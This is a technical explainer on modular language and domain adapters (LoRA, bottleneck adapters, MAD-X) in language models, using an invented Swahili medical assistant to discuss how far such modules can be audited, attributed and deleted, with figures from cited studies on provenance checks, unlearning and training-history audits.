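# Separate language and domain modules in deployed language models: how far each can be inspected and removed

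## What language and domain modules are, and what it takes to inspect or remove one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece, using billions of learned numbers called weights. To adapt an existing model to another language or subject, developers can retrain all of its weights, or they can leave those unchanged and train a much smaller set of extra weights, called a *module*. The module is stored in its own file, and developers can switch it on or off. A language module adapts the model to a language, such as Swahili, while a domain module adapts it to a subject area, such as medicine, or to a type of text. The pretrained model, whose weights stay frozen while the modules train, is called the *base model*.

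Suppose a hospital's patients write to an assistant in Swahili. It consists of a frozen base model, a Swahili module and a medical module trained on clinical records. An auditor wants to know what the medical module learned from those records. Later the hospital loses the right to use them, and the operator has to remove them from the system. If each module held only the language or domain it was named for, the auditor could examine one file, the operator could delete it, and the assistant would handle Swahili as well as before.

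The hospital is invented, but modules like the ones it uses have been built. Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, added Swahili to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, using about 1.2 billion tokens (word fragments) of Swahili text. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a medical module for a Llama 3.1 model of the same size. The module was trained to write discharge summaries on more than 40,000 patient records from the critical-care database MIMIC-III. In *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), by contrast, a single module carries both the Arabic and the medicine, so an operator who wanted to keep one and remove the other would have no separate file to delete.

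### The frozen base and two kinds of module

In *Adapters*, which describes a software library for such modules, Poth, Sterz and colleagues (2023) write the base model's parameters as Θ and the module's as Φ. Training adjusts Φ to minimize error on the new data and leaves Θ unchanged, so one base can carry many modules, and adding one does not overwrite another. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) tested modules on a set of nine language-understanding tasks. They needed 1.3 times the base model's parameters in total, compared with nine times when retraining a full copy for each task. The average score was 80.0 with modules and 80.4 with full retraining.

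Their module is the *bottleneck adapter*. A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, is a stack of layers, and between layers each token exists as a list of d numbers, its hidden state. The adapter takes the hidden state h and projects it down to a much shorter list of m numbers, applies a non-linear function, projects the result back up to d numbers and adds it to h:

h + W_up · σ(W_down · h)

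Here σ is the non-linear function, and the formula leaves out the small bias terms. With them, one adapter has 2md + d + m parameters. If the projections start near zero, the adapter at first passes h through almost unchanged, so training begins from the base model's behaviour.

*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, works on the weight matrices themselves and inserts no new layer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep a pretrained matrix W₀ frozen and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

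W = W₀ + sBA

The module's *update* is the whole change it makes to the base weights, ΔW = sBA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r limits how many independent directions the update can act in. The factor s equals α/r, where α is a constant the developers set. Owodunni and Kumar used a rank of 8 and an α of 16, so s was 2. B starts at zero, so the module has no effect before training.

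Low-rank modules are useful because they take far less storage than full copies of a model. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the full matrix. A bottleneck adapter with d = 4,096 and m = 16 is nearly the same size, at 135,184 parameters. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted version from 350 GB to 35 MB by using rank 4 and adapting only two kinds of matrix. One hundred such modules plus the base model take about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

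LoRA also matters to an auditor because its update can be merged into the base model. Since sBA has the same shape as W₀, an operator can add it to the base weights, and the model then runs as fast as an unmodified one. Bottleneck adapters cannot be merged this way because their non-linear step does not fold into a matrix, and in Hu and colleagues' timings on GPT-2 medium they slowed single short inputs by 20% to 30%. Operators therefore have a practical reason to merge, and the discharge-summary module was merged into its base. Anyone who still has B and A can subtract the update again, but someone who receives only the merged weights has a single matrix in which the base and the update are combined. The alternative is to keep the files separate and swap modules as needed. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) reports that swapping language modules on a shared base can preserve performance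 in each language, with some serving overhead, though it also cites several studies that found LoRA ineffective for language training.

### Where the approach came from, and four choices that describe it

Splitting a neural network into specialised parts goes back at least to the "experts" of the early 1990s. The version with a frozen base came from image recognition. In *Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters*, Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2017) added small domain-specific modules to a shared network so that it could handle traffic signs, flowers, handwritten characters and seven other kinds of image. A module with all its coefficients at zero has no effect, and they noted that training only the modules preserves the original model exactly. Houlsby and colleagues applied the method to text two years later. Pfeiffer's doctoral thesis, *Modular and Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning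 of Language Models* (2023), collects much of the later work, including a platform for sharing modules (AdapterHub) and a method for stacking a task module on a language module (MAD-X).

Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) survey this work in *Modular Deep Learning* and sort it by four more or less independent design choices.

Modular designs differ first in the kind of module they use. LoRA alters the base model's parameters, a bottleneck adapter adds a function between its layers, and other methods attach learned values to the input. Designs also differ in how they decide which modules act on a given input, which the survey calls routing. A person can fix the rule in advance, such as using the Swahili module for Swahili questions, or a trained component called a router can choose. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) describes a router that compares each query with a stored prototype of every LoRA module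 in a library and combines the closest matches. Aggregation is how the active modules' effects are combined, which can mean adding updates, averaging outputs, or feeding one module's output into the next. The last difference is the training setting. Developers can train modules jointly with the base from the beginning, add them one after another, or attach them to a finished, frozen model.

In the hospital example, we assume the model has two LoRA modules, each trained separately on top of a finished base model. Both are switched on for every clinical question in Swahili, and their updates are added together. These assumptions favour an auditor, because each departure from them makes the modules harder to tell apart.

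### Four requirements, and why a separate file is not enough

The claim that a module is separate can mean several things, and it helps to hold each system to all of them:

1. The operator knows the module's origin: who trained it, on what data, and for which base model.
2. An auditor can examine the module's content and establish what it has learned, including things its label does not mention.
3. An auditor can tell the module's contribution to an answer from the contributions of the base model and the other modules.
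4. The operator can delete the module without leaving a trace of it in the system and without damaging what stays.

Storing the module in its own file helps establish its origin, because there is a definite object to document and check, but it isn't enough. The audit in *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) rejected two of six public LoRA modules listed for one Llama model, one of them because it belonged to a different base model. A separate file by itself helps much less than it seems to with content, contribution and deletion.

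The content of the medical file is hard to inspect because the file is a long series of matrices. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that nobody can cleanly locate a particular training example in a model's parameters, since the parameters are not directly or easily interpretable. This is as true of a small module as of a large model. A LoRA file also does nothing without its base model, because BA is a correction to the base weights W₀ and its effect depends on them.

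A module's label also doesn't show which languages an auditor should test. In one of Owodunni and Kumar's Swahili runs, accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 39.24% to 45.46% in Swahili. But it fell from 52.05% to 44.78% in German and from 47.39% to 37.59% in Thai, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Finding these drops required tests in German and Thai, which an auditor of a Swahili module might well not think to run, and reading the weights would not have revealed them.

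The contribution of a module looks easy to isolate at first. For a single weight matrix with input x, the hospital's two updates simply add:

W₀x + ΔW_Swahili x + ΔW_medical x

An auditor can separately compute the three terms in the sum, one each from the base model, the language module and the domain module. But the sum then passes through non-linear functions, after which the modules' effects no longer simply add. Suppose a unit outputs zero unless its input exceeds 1, the base supplies 0, and each module supplies 0.6. Either module alone produces no output, but both together do, so it makes little sense to ask which of them caused it. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is called the *interaction*. In the next layer, the input x already includes changes made by both modules, so each of the three terms depends on both modules.

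Houlsby and colleagues showed how large the effect can be, even within a single module. They trained adapters in all twelve layers of BERT-base for MNLI, an English test of the same type as XNLI, then removed some without retraining. Removing the adapters from any one layer reduced accuracy by at most 2%, and twelve such losses would add up to at most 24%. But removing all the adapters reduced accuracy by more than half, from roughly 84% to 37%, the score for always giving the most common answer. An auditor who had tested the layers only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered much. Two separately trained modules may not interact this strongly, but keeping them in separate files does not prevent it.

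### Parameter removal and influence removal

Deleting a module is technically trivial. The library that Poth and colleagues built has a command for it, alongside commands for adding and saving one. This is *parameter removal*, which deletes the module's weights.

Even that requires the operator to know which parameters and stored data belong to the module. Houlsby and colleagues trained new normalisation parameters and a new output layer together with their adapters. The variant that Owodunni and Kumar recommend also retrains the base model's word embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and its final output layer. Deleting only the adapter or LoRA matrices leaves these other changes in place, so the operator also has to restore the original values. A system like *LoRAWeaver* stores a prototype for each module, which the operator would have to delete too.

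The hospital, however, had an obligation concerning its records, and those records had affected more than the weights. *Influence removal* means leaving the system as if the module's training data had never been used. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term "machine unlearning" should mean only this. Let D be all the training data and F the part to forget. Exact unlearning then produces a model with the same probability distribution as one retrained from scratch on D without F. The definition uses distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Exact equality is rarely attainable for large models, so most work accepts a result within some stated distance of the retrained one.

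Modules can make it easier to remove the influence of training data. If the clinical records had never existed, the hospital would have its base model and its Swahili module but no medical module. Deleting the medical module's file produces exactly that system, provided the base model was never trained on the records and nobody used the medical module or its output to make any other part. Removing the parameters then also removes the records' influence, without retraining. This shortcut isn't available for a model that learned the records through its full set of weights.

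The conditions are easy to break, though. Engineers may have trained the Swahili module with the medical module switched on, so that the Swahili module adjusted to it. They may have tuned the router on clinical questions, or used the assistant's answers as training text for the next module. In each case, deleting the medical module's file leaves some of its influence behind. Deletion may also do damage if the Swahili module had come to depend on the medical module's corrections.

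Asking the assistant medical questions afterwards does not show which case applies. Yoon and colleagues note that a model can fail to produce an answer while the training that taught it the answer still affects it in other ways. A filter that blocks every clinical question would pass a test made of such questions without removing anything. Correct answers don't prove that the deletion failed either, because a base model pretrained on web text has learned some medicine and will still answer some questions after a perfect deletion. The useful comparison is with a system that never had the module, which the operator must either have kept or build.

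Deleting a whole module can also remove more than an erasure request covers. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Bogen and colleagues observe that whether this right covers trained models is still under debate. If it does, and one patient out of 40,000 asks for erasure, deleting the medical module would remove her record along with everyone else's and leave the hospital without the module. To remove only her record, the operator would have to train the module again without it. That takes far less computation than retraining an eight-billion-parameter model, but it is possible only if the hospital still has the other records and the right to use them.

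## Training a language module and a domain module separately

How the hospital's engineers train its medical module largely determines whether the hospital can later examine or delete it. They have to settle on a base model, choose a corpus for each module, decide where the modules attach, train each module while the base stays frozen, and store a record of the training data with the finished file.

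### The steps in order

A module fits only the weights it was trained on, and the base model's name alone doesn't identify those weights. *GenKnowSub* (Bagherifard, Rajabi and colleagues, 2025) trained modules on a version of Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, that stores each weight in four bits. On the uncompressed Phi-3-mini, the same modules would adjust slightly different weights. The base model may also have been trained further before any modules were added. For English-to-Irish translation, *SemiAdapt and SemiLoRA* (McGiff and Nikolov, 2025) first retrained all of NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, on general text, then trained a LoRA module for each domain. Deleting all of those modules would leave the retrained model, which would still be influenced by the general text.

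The next step is choosing the corpora, where most problems with separate modules start. A language module usually trains on plain text by predicting hidden words or the next word, which requires no labeling. A domain module can train the same way on medical articles, or it can train on questions paired with model answers.

The engineers also choose where each module attaches, and whether the language and domain modules share layers or get different ones. In *Neutral Residues*, Signe Talla, Grave and Jégou (2024) added languages to models trained mostly on English. The extra weights worked better beside each layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, than in the attention part, which passes information between tokens. Hu and colleagues had preferred attention for LoRA, and Signe Talla and colleagues suspect the results differ because learning a task is a different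 problem from absorbing a large body of new knowledge. On a one-billion-parameter English model, enlarging the French module from 5% to 50% of the base's parameters raised average accuracy in French from 40.5 to 44.3 and barely changed accuracy in English.

The engineers then train the Swahili update to minimize the error on Swahili text, L_Swahili(W₀ + ΔW_Swahili). In a separate run, they train the medical update to minimize L_medical(W₀ + ΔW_medical). Neither run depends on the other, so they can take place at the same time or in different organisations.

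The data record should list the exact base model, the corpora and any filters applied to them, every parameter that training changed, and any other module active during training. Engineers have to write it during training because nobody can recover this information from the weights afterwards. Published work leaves gaps in this record. For example, Bagherifard and colleagues describe the text behind some of their modules as Wikipedia, but their appendix lists the dataset as *wikisource*. Wikisource is a separate project that collects books and historical documents, so an auditor would have to ask which of the two they used.

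### MAD-X: exchanging the language under a task

Many later systems follow a procedure that Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *MAD-X*, designed for languages with little labelled data. One of their tasks was to mark the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Suppose the labelled examples are in English and the text to be marked is in Quechua. Their main base model was XLM-R Base, which has 270 million parameters and saw 100 languages in pretraining, but not Quechua. The procedure runs as follows:

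1. Train an English language adapter on English Wikipedia, and separately a Quechua language adapter on Quechua Wikipedia. In both runs the model predicts hidden words, and the base stays frozen.
2. Switch on the English adapter, freeze it as well, and place a new task adapter on top of it in every layer.
3. Train the task adapter on the labelled English examples. Nothing else changes.
4. Take out the English adapter, put the Quechua adapter in its place, and keep the task adapter. The system can now mark names in Quechua, without a single labelled Quechua example.

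Within one layer, let h be the hidden state and r the output of the layer's feed-forward network. The language adapter (LA) and the task adapter (TA) then compute

LA = U_L · ReLU(D_L · h) + r

TA = U_T · ReLU(D_T · LA) + r

where D and U are the usual down- and up-projections and ReLU, the non-linear function, turns negative numbers into zero. The task adapter takes the language adapter's output as its input. The exchange in step 4 therefore works only if Quechua text, after passing through its own adapter, looks enough like English text that has passed through the English one. It also requires a frozen base. If task training had altered the base model, the Quechua adapter would no longer fit it.

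Each language module has a second part, because XLM-R's vocabulary suits some languages badly. This *invertible adapter* sits on the word embeddings. It splits a token's vector into two halves, e₁ and e₂, and computes

o₁ = F(e₂) + e₁ and o₂ = G(o₁) + e₂

where F and G are small networks. Subtracting in reverse order recovers the original halves: e₂ = o₂ − G(o₁), then e₁ = o₁ − F(e₂). XLM-R uses one table both to read tokens and to predict them, so a single set of parameters can adapt the input and, run backwards, the output. An operator who removes a language has to remove this part too.

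Pfeiffer and colleagues tested MAD-X, which combines language and task adapters, on finding names in text across every pairing of 16 source and 16 target languages. MAD-X averaged 38.2 on F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed names and false ones, while retraining all of XLM-R on the source language averaged 32.6. Task adapters alone averaged 29.8, so the language adapters contributed. The adapters for one language and one task added 8.25 million parameters, about 3% of the base model, and most of these were in the language adapter. The researchers also used the same language adapters for question answering and for a test of everyday cause and effect. On question answering, where all the languages had plenty of data, MAD-X only matched the retrained model.

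These results show that people can train language and task adapters in separate runs and recombine them. They are weaker evidence that the task adapter contains no English. It is meant to capture what the task has in common across languages, and keeping the English adapter fixed during training should reduce how much English it learns. But an F1 score measures how well the combination works, and a task adapter that contains a good deal of English might still work in Quechua.

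The task adapter's training wasn't fully separate either, because it used the English adapter's output. If the owner of the English text withdrew it, deleting the English adapter would leave that text's influence in the task adapter. The task data didn't affect the English adapter, which was finished before the task training began.

### Mixed content in the training data

Two modules trained separately can still overlap in what they contain, because every text has both a language and a subject. Suppose the hospital's records are in English and its engineers collect Swahili text from news sites. The Swahili module then also learns how news is written and what it covers, and the medical module also learns clinical English.

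| | News | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | Plentiful, but neither module trains on it | Trains the medical module |
| **Swahili** | Trains the Swahili module | Missing, although the patients' questions belong here |

One corpus is Swahili news and the other is English medical text, so the modules differ in both language and subject. If the Swahili module makes the assistant's answers shorter, the cause could be Swahili or news style. Comparing it with the medical module doesn't identify which. Even if the effects simply add, the auditor can measure only two sums, Swahili + news and English + medicine, but would need four separate values.

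A third module trained on English news would help. It shares its subject with the Swahili module, so the difference between those two comes from the language. It shares its language with the medical module, so that difference comes from the subject. This reasoning still assumes that medicine has the same effect in Swahili as in English. To check it, the auditor needs all four cells:

(Swahili medicine − Swahili news) − (English medicine − English news)

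If the result is zero, the effects of language and subject add together. If it isn't, Swahili medical text has an effect that neither module could learn from its own corpus, and the hospital has no data to estimate it. Even a full table allows only comparisons such as Swahili against English, because all text is in some language.

Real corpora are lopsided in this way. MAD-X trained its language adapters only on Wikipedia, so each one also learned an encyclopaedic style. Wikipedia had six million articles in English but only 56,000 in Swahili and 22,000 in Quechua. Signe Talla and colleagues kept only web pages that a classifier rated as similar to Wikipedia articles, textbooks, news or scientific papers, so their "French" is edited, informative French with little everyday chat.

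The Irish corpus that McGiff and Nikolov assembled has a problem similar to the hospital's. Of its 1.32 million sentence pairs, 813,000 come from a dictionary and school exam papers, and 478,000 are legal text. Only 8,600 (0.65%) are medical, and these come from a COVID-19 collection. A module trained on the whole corpus would learn Irish, but mostly the Irish of definitions, exam questions and legislation. The source labels are also rough. Many sentences in a legal corpus have no legal content, so McGiff and Nikolov used a classifier to assign a domain to each sentence.

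### Attempts to reduce it

The obvious remedy is to collect the missing text. If that is impossible, engineers can try to subtract the unwanted content after training, make the module less likely to learn it during training, or divide the data more carefully.

Bagherifard and colleagues chose subtraction. They suspected that a module trained for a task also picks up general knowledge that the base model already has, and that this surplus gets in the way when modules are reused. To capture the surplus, they trained a general LoRA module on 5,000 segments of ordinary text, 512 words each, and subtracted it from every task module:

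LoRA_residual = LoRA_task − LoRA_general

They made one general module each for English, German and French, and a fourth by averaging the three. They trained each of the ten task modules on about 2,000 English examples. A router called Arrow then picked the three most relevant modules for every token in every layer. The table gives average accuracy on tests that none of the modules had been trained for.

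| Task modules on Phi-3-mini | English tests | German tests | French tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model only) | 63.35 | 39.64 | 44.08 |
| Unmodified | 65.56 | 42.09 | 44.02 |
| Minus English general module | 66.43 | 44.69 | 46.34 |
| Minus German general module | 66.68 | 45.24 | 45.15 |
| Minus French general module | 67.03 | 44.88 | 47.64 |
| Minus average of the three | 67.17 | 45.99 | 47.05 |

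Subtracting a language module raised the scores in every column. Removing just any shared component did not have the same effect. When Bagherifard and colleagues subtracted the average of the task modules, the English score fell to 62.25, below the base model's. On the English tests, subtracting the English module helped least. On the German tests, subtracting the German module helped more than subtracting the English or French one. This is hard to explain if subtraction takes a language out of a module, because German scores should then fall. Bagherifard and colleagues conclude that even modules tied to one language encode widely shared knowledge. That is plausible, but it means nobody can say exactly what the subtraction removed.

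Subtraction may not help the Swahili assistant. On Phi-2, an older model that is weak in German and French, subtraction improved English by about one point and gave no gain in German or French. The tests covered no language with little data, and Swahili may well behave as German and French did on Phi-2. Subtraction also complicates the data record, because the residual module depends on both the task data and the general text, so a duty to erase either one also applies to the module.

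Signe Talla and colleagues tried to prevent the overlap during training. Their *neutral residues* are added blocks that should output almost nothing on the kind of text the base model already handles. Each block sits beside a feed-forward network, and a gate multiplies its output. The gate uses ReLU, so it can close completely. Nine-tenths of the training text is in the new language. The rest is English Wikipedia, standing in for the base model's original data, which outsiders seldom have. On the English part, the loss has a second term:

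L = L_prediction + α · (average absolute size of the block's output)

Training slightly penalizes the block for any output on English text, with α set at 0.01. The initial weights are also unusually small, which keeps the model close to the original for longer.

They tested the method on Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, with modules 20% of its size. They added French, Danish, Hungarian and Slovak in four separate runs, and mathematics, taught in English, in a further experiment. The first two columns of figures below are averages over the four languages.

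| Method | English after adding a language | Added language | English after adding maths | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Gemma 2B | 53.2 | 37.8 | 53.9 | 20.0 |
| Retraining all weights | 47.3 | 42.6 | 46.2 | 58.4 |
| LoRA | 49.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 57.6 |
| Ordinary adapters | 50.9 | 41.1 | 48.1 | 47.6 |
| Neutral residues | 52.3 | 42.1 | 48.6 | 54.4 |

When the method was used to add a new language, English performance fell by about one point, compared with four for LoRA, and the new language improved more than with LoRA or ordinary adapters. When it was used to add mathematics, English performance fell by more than five points, almost as much as with ordinary adapters. Signe Talla and colleagues think this happened because mathematical English is too similar to general English, and the Wikipedia text wasn't enough to tell the two apart. The gate can separate French from English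 because almost every word looks different. An English medical module is more like the mathematics case, so the remedy is likely to be weakest for the module the hospital most needs to isolate.

The gate seems to matter more than the penalty. On the smaller English model, ordinary adapters scored 45.1 in English and 41.3 in French. With the gate alone, the scores were 46.4 and 42.8, and with the penalty added they were 47.1 and 43.6. The blocks still had some effect on English biomedical abstracts, where the prediction error was 0.668 with neutral residues and 0.663 for the unmodified model; the two would have been equal if the blocks had produced no output. In a test on a newer Gemma model that already knew several languages, neutral residues preserved most of the old languages slightly better than ordinary adapters did, but the model learned the new ones less well. The French module's data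 record has to list English Wikipedia, because the method trains on it.

Both remedies take the modules' labels as given. In *SemiAdapt-Instruct*, McGiff, Mekaoui and colleagues (2026) derived the domains from the data. They pooled eight English collections of instructions and answers (509,174 examples) on subjects including programming, finance and medicine. Their first method turned each instruction into a vector and grouped nearby vectors into 17 clusters. BERTopic, a topic-modelling program, found 107 topics, which they also merged into 24. The last method used a classifier to assign each instruction to one of those 24. They then trained one LoRA module per domain on Mistral 7B, an open model. At run time, a new instruction goes to the module whose training instructions have the closest average vector.

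They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. With 17 clusters, the separate modules scored 0.431, compared with 0.428 for a single LoRA trained on everything and 0.408 for full retraining. With the other groupings, the separate modules scored slightly below the single LoRA. In blind comparisons, GPT-4o chose the 17 modules' answers over the single LoRA's 48.8% of the time, which is close to a tie.

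The domains were poorly separated. The 17 clusters scored 0.029 on a standard measure of how distinct clusters are, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that they overlap. Three clusters covered medicine, one each for clinical medicine, medical information and genetics. These overlapped and lay close to the clusters for writing and general knowledge. McGiff and colleagues suggest that answering medical questions also draws on general language skills.

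Sorting by topic can also make deletion harder. One of the eight collections is a finance dataset with 68,912 examples, about 62,000 of them used for training. The only finance cluster holds 20,204 examples. Even if all of these came from the finance dataset, more than 40,000 of the dataset's other examples must have trained other modules. An operator who lost the right to the dataset could delete the finance module and still leave most of the data's influence in the system. Grouping by source gives less coherent domains but makes it much easier to tell which module to delete. If a corpus may have to be removed later, it is safer to keep it in its own module and sort by topic only within it.

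### Independent or joint training

The hospital's assistant will run on W₀ + ΔW_Swahili + ΔW_medical, but neither module's training loss is computed with both updates applied. If the updates push the same weights in opposite directions, each training run can still reach a satisfactory error, and the conflict appears only when someone switches both modules on.

Joint training computes the loss with both modules active and their updates added together, so a conflict between them raises the error, which the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) then reduces. Developers can also add a penalty that keeps the two updates in different directions. But the clinical records also help to shape the Swahili module, so deleting the medical file no longer removes all their influence.

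Training modules separately lowers performance by different amounts in different studies. Khelli, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *What Causes Knowledge Loss in Multilingual Language Models?*, trained XLM-R in 52 languages to pick out details such as times and places from short commands. One LoRA module of rank 32, trained on all the languages together, reached an average F1 of 74.19. Fifty-two separate modules did slightly worse, averaging 72.14, and at rank 256 the gap shrank from two points to about one. A single module trained on one language after another did much worse, averaging 60.24, because each new language damaged what the module had already learned.

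In the *SemiAdapt-Instruct* experiments, the loss from separate training was close to zero. The difference may be because the 52 languages shared one task, so examples in one language could improve results in others, while programming and medical genetics have less in common. Neither study tested the hospital's arrangement, though. Khelli and colleagues used one language module at a time and McGiff and colleagues used one domain module at a time, so their scores could not reflect a conflict between two active modules.

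Training modules separately also makes them easy to update. McGiff and colleagues retrained their algorithms module on its old data plus 4,199 new programming examples, leaving the other 16 modules unchanged. The module's ROUGE-L score on similar problems rose from 0.454 to 0.553. The single LoRA scored 0.442, but it had not been trained on the new examples, so the comparison doesn't show which design learns better. McGiff and colleagues argue that adding a domain to a jointly trained set means retraining the whole system.

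Some designs fall between the two. Srinath K, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Continual-learning for Modelling Low-Resource Languages from Large Language Models*, use a MAD-X adapter for each language on a frozen XLM-R, but add a shared *replay adapter* that trains alongside them. Every tenth batch updates only the shared adapter, using English sentences with some words replaced by words from the languages learned so far. On a test of recognizing what a user wants, average accuracy was 84.5% without replay, 90.4% with their best version, and 92.2% when they trained on all languages jointly. The shared adapter closes most of the gap with joint training, but it is influenced by every language in the sequence, so deleting the French adapter would leave some of the French data's influence in the shared one.

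For a hospital that may have to give up its records, independent training is the better choice, and losing a point or two is reasonable if it keeps the records out of the other modules' training. If one module has to train on top of another, the second depends on the first, and the first stays unaffected, as with the task adapter in MAD-X. The engineers should therefore finish training the language modules before they use the clinical records. That keeps the records from affecting the Swahili module, but it does not test the Swahili and medical modules together. If the records are in English, the medical module would train on top of an English module and would first run with the Swahili one when the engineers swap the two language modules.

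## Inspecting one module: origin, behaviour and content

An auditor can best understand the hospital's medical module before the Swahili module is switched on, because only the base model and the medical module can then affect an answer. The auditor wants to know where the module came from, how it changes the base model's behaviour, and what it learned from the clinical records. The auditor can establish much of the origin from paperwork and simple arithmetic, and much of the behaviour through ordinary testing, but the content is far harder to establish.

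### The declared base and the size of the update

The hospital trained its own medical module, but many operators download modules from public sites such as Hugging Face. *Audit Before You Merge* proposes two checks to run on a downloaded LoRA module before using it. The first compares the base model named in the module's configuration file with the one the operator runs. The names must match exactly, so a module for Llama 3 fails on Llama 3.1. The second measures the total size of the update:

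size = √( Σ ‖sBA‖² )

The sum is over all the weight matrices that the module changes, and ‖sBA‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A module passes if its size is above 1.0. The check uses the product because only the product is added to the base weights. Doubling B and halving A would change both matrices but not the update.

Two of the six modules listed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed. One, published as a code specialist, had a size of 0.02 and changed no test score by as much as half a point. The other had a size of about 46, and its public page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. The four that passed had sizes from 1.07 to 16.62, and any threshold between 0.1 and 1.0 would have given the same verdicts.

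To find out how common such problems are, the researchers sampled 80 public modules from search results, 40 for the same Llama model and 40 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Only six (7.5%) passed, all for Llama. Eighteen would not load. Of the 62 that did, 41 were listed for a different base and 11 had a size close to zero. The 7.5% figure describes how often someone who picks a module from the search results gets one that suits the intended base. It doesn't mean that 92.5% of public modules are broken, since almost all the Mistral modules were for version 0.1 or 0.2 and may work well there.

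A module on the wrong base can do a lot of damage. The researchers merged sets of modules into Llama by adding their updates and tested the result on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Unmodified Llama solved 70.7% of them. With the four accepted modules merged, the score was 9.2 points below that. With the two rejected modules in place of the accepted code and medical ones, it was 21.7 points below. Nearly all of the extra loss came from the wrong-base module. Adding the tiny "code" module to the accepted four lowered the score by a further 0.3 points, while adding the wrong-base module lowered it by a further 23.4. Anyone who had skipped the check could easily have blamed this loss on interference between modules.

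Modules that pass both checks can still harm the model. In the main experiment, merging the four accepted modules at full strength lowered the score on GSM8K by 10.5 points and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, by 18.3. Halving every update before merging brought GSM8K back to 70.5%, but HumanEval recovered only to 56.1%, compared with 62.8% for the unmodified model. The GSM8K recovery is less impressive than it looks, because none of the four modules clearly improved that score when used alone, so weakening them gave up no clear gain.

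The base check depends on the uploader having filled in the configuration file correctly. The researchers also ran ten short prompts through Llama with and without each module and compared the predicted next tokens. This exposed the tiny module, whose top prediction matched the base model's every time. It missed the wrong-base module, which matched on eight of the ten prompts, as often as the accepted code module. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are so similar that a module for one still produces fluent text on the other. The damage appears only in longer tasks, so the configuration file was better evidence of this fault than the short prompts.

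### Checking a claimed training history

The right base and a plausible size reveal nothing about the training data. If the hospital pays a contractor to train the medical module, it also has to trust the contractor's account of the training. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, describe a way to check such an account:

1. At every training step, the contractor records the error, the size of the change to the module's weights, and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the data batch and the training state. Every few steps, the contractor also saves a complete checkpoint, which includes the optimiser's internal values, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data.
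2. When training ends, the contractor seals the records with a further hash, so that any later edit would be detectable.
3. Only then does the auditor choose, at random, which steps to check.
4. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training up to that step, and compares the result with the record bit for bit.

Xia and colleagues tried this on a 100-step LoRA run with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They planted a false error report at step 19, a false weight-change report at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor's random draw included step 35. The contractor had recorded a weight change of zero for that step, but repeating the training produced a change of about 0.085, so the auditor rejected the run. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. The draw had not included step 19, and the auditor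 stopped before reaching step 51, but separate checks aimed at those steps caught both faults.

How much a pass proves depends on how many steps the auditor checks. If k of N steps are false and the auditor picks s of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(N−k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With 200 steps and ten checks, the chance is 5% if one step is false and 41% if ten are. The auditor can improve these odds by concentrating on steps with unusual records. When Xia and colleagues quadrupled the learning rate at five of 200 steps, 19 guided checks gave a 90% chance of hitting one of them, compared with 74 unguided checks. For skipped updates, guidance made matters worse in two of three runs and raised the number of checks to 92. They also worked out these numbers with knowledge of where the false steps were,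 which a real auditor wouldn't have.

The method suits the hospital less well than an ordinary client because the auditor has to see the training batches, which means reading patient records. The auditor also needs the same type of processor and software as the contractor, and the recording slowed the training of 7-billion-parameter models by 13% to 50%. A pass verifies only the steps the auditor repeated, and a contractor who trained faithfully on harmful data would also pass. The prototype checks the batches' hashes but does not prove that the batches belong to the agreed dataset. The contractor must record the training as it happens, so the method doesn't work for a module downloaded from a public site without those records.

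### Testing one module against the base

To test a module's behaviour, an auditor puts the same questions to the base model alone and to the base with that one module. Some questions should cover the module's purpose, and the rest should cover abilities it is supposed to leave unchanged. For the medical module, the first group would include clinical questions and discharge summaries, and the second would include Swahili, arithmetic, everyday conversation and the refusal of dangerous requests. The second group is easy to neglect, but it can reveal damage to other abilities, such as the damage the Swahili module did to German and Thai.

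*Audit Before You Merge* includes tests of this kind for its four accepted modules. The scores are percentages.

| Module | Test | Base alone | With the module | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 15.4 | 16.4 | +1.0 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.7 | 66.0 | −4.7 |
| Code | HumanEval (programming) | 62.8 | 59.8 | −3.0 |
| General language | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 53.1 | 55.7 | +2.6 |
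| General language | GSM8K | 70.7 | 65.4 | −5.3 |
| Medical | GSM8K | 70.7 | 72.3 | +1.6 |

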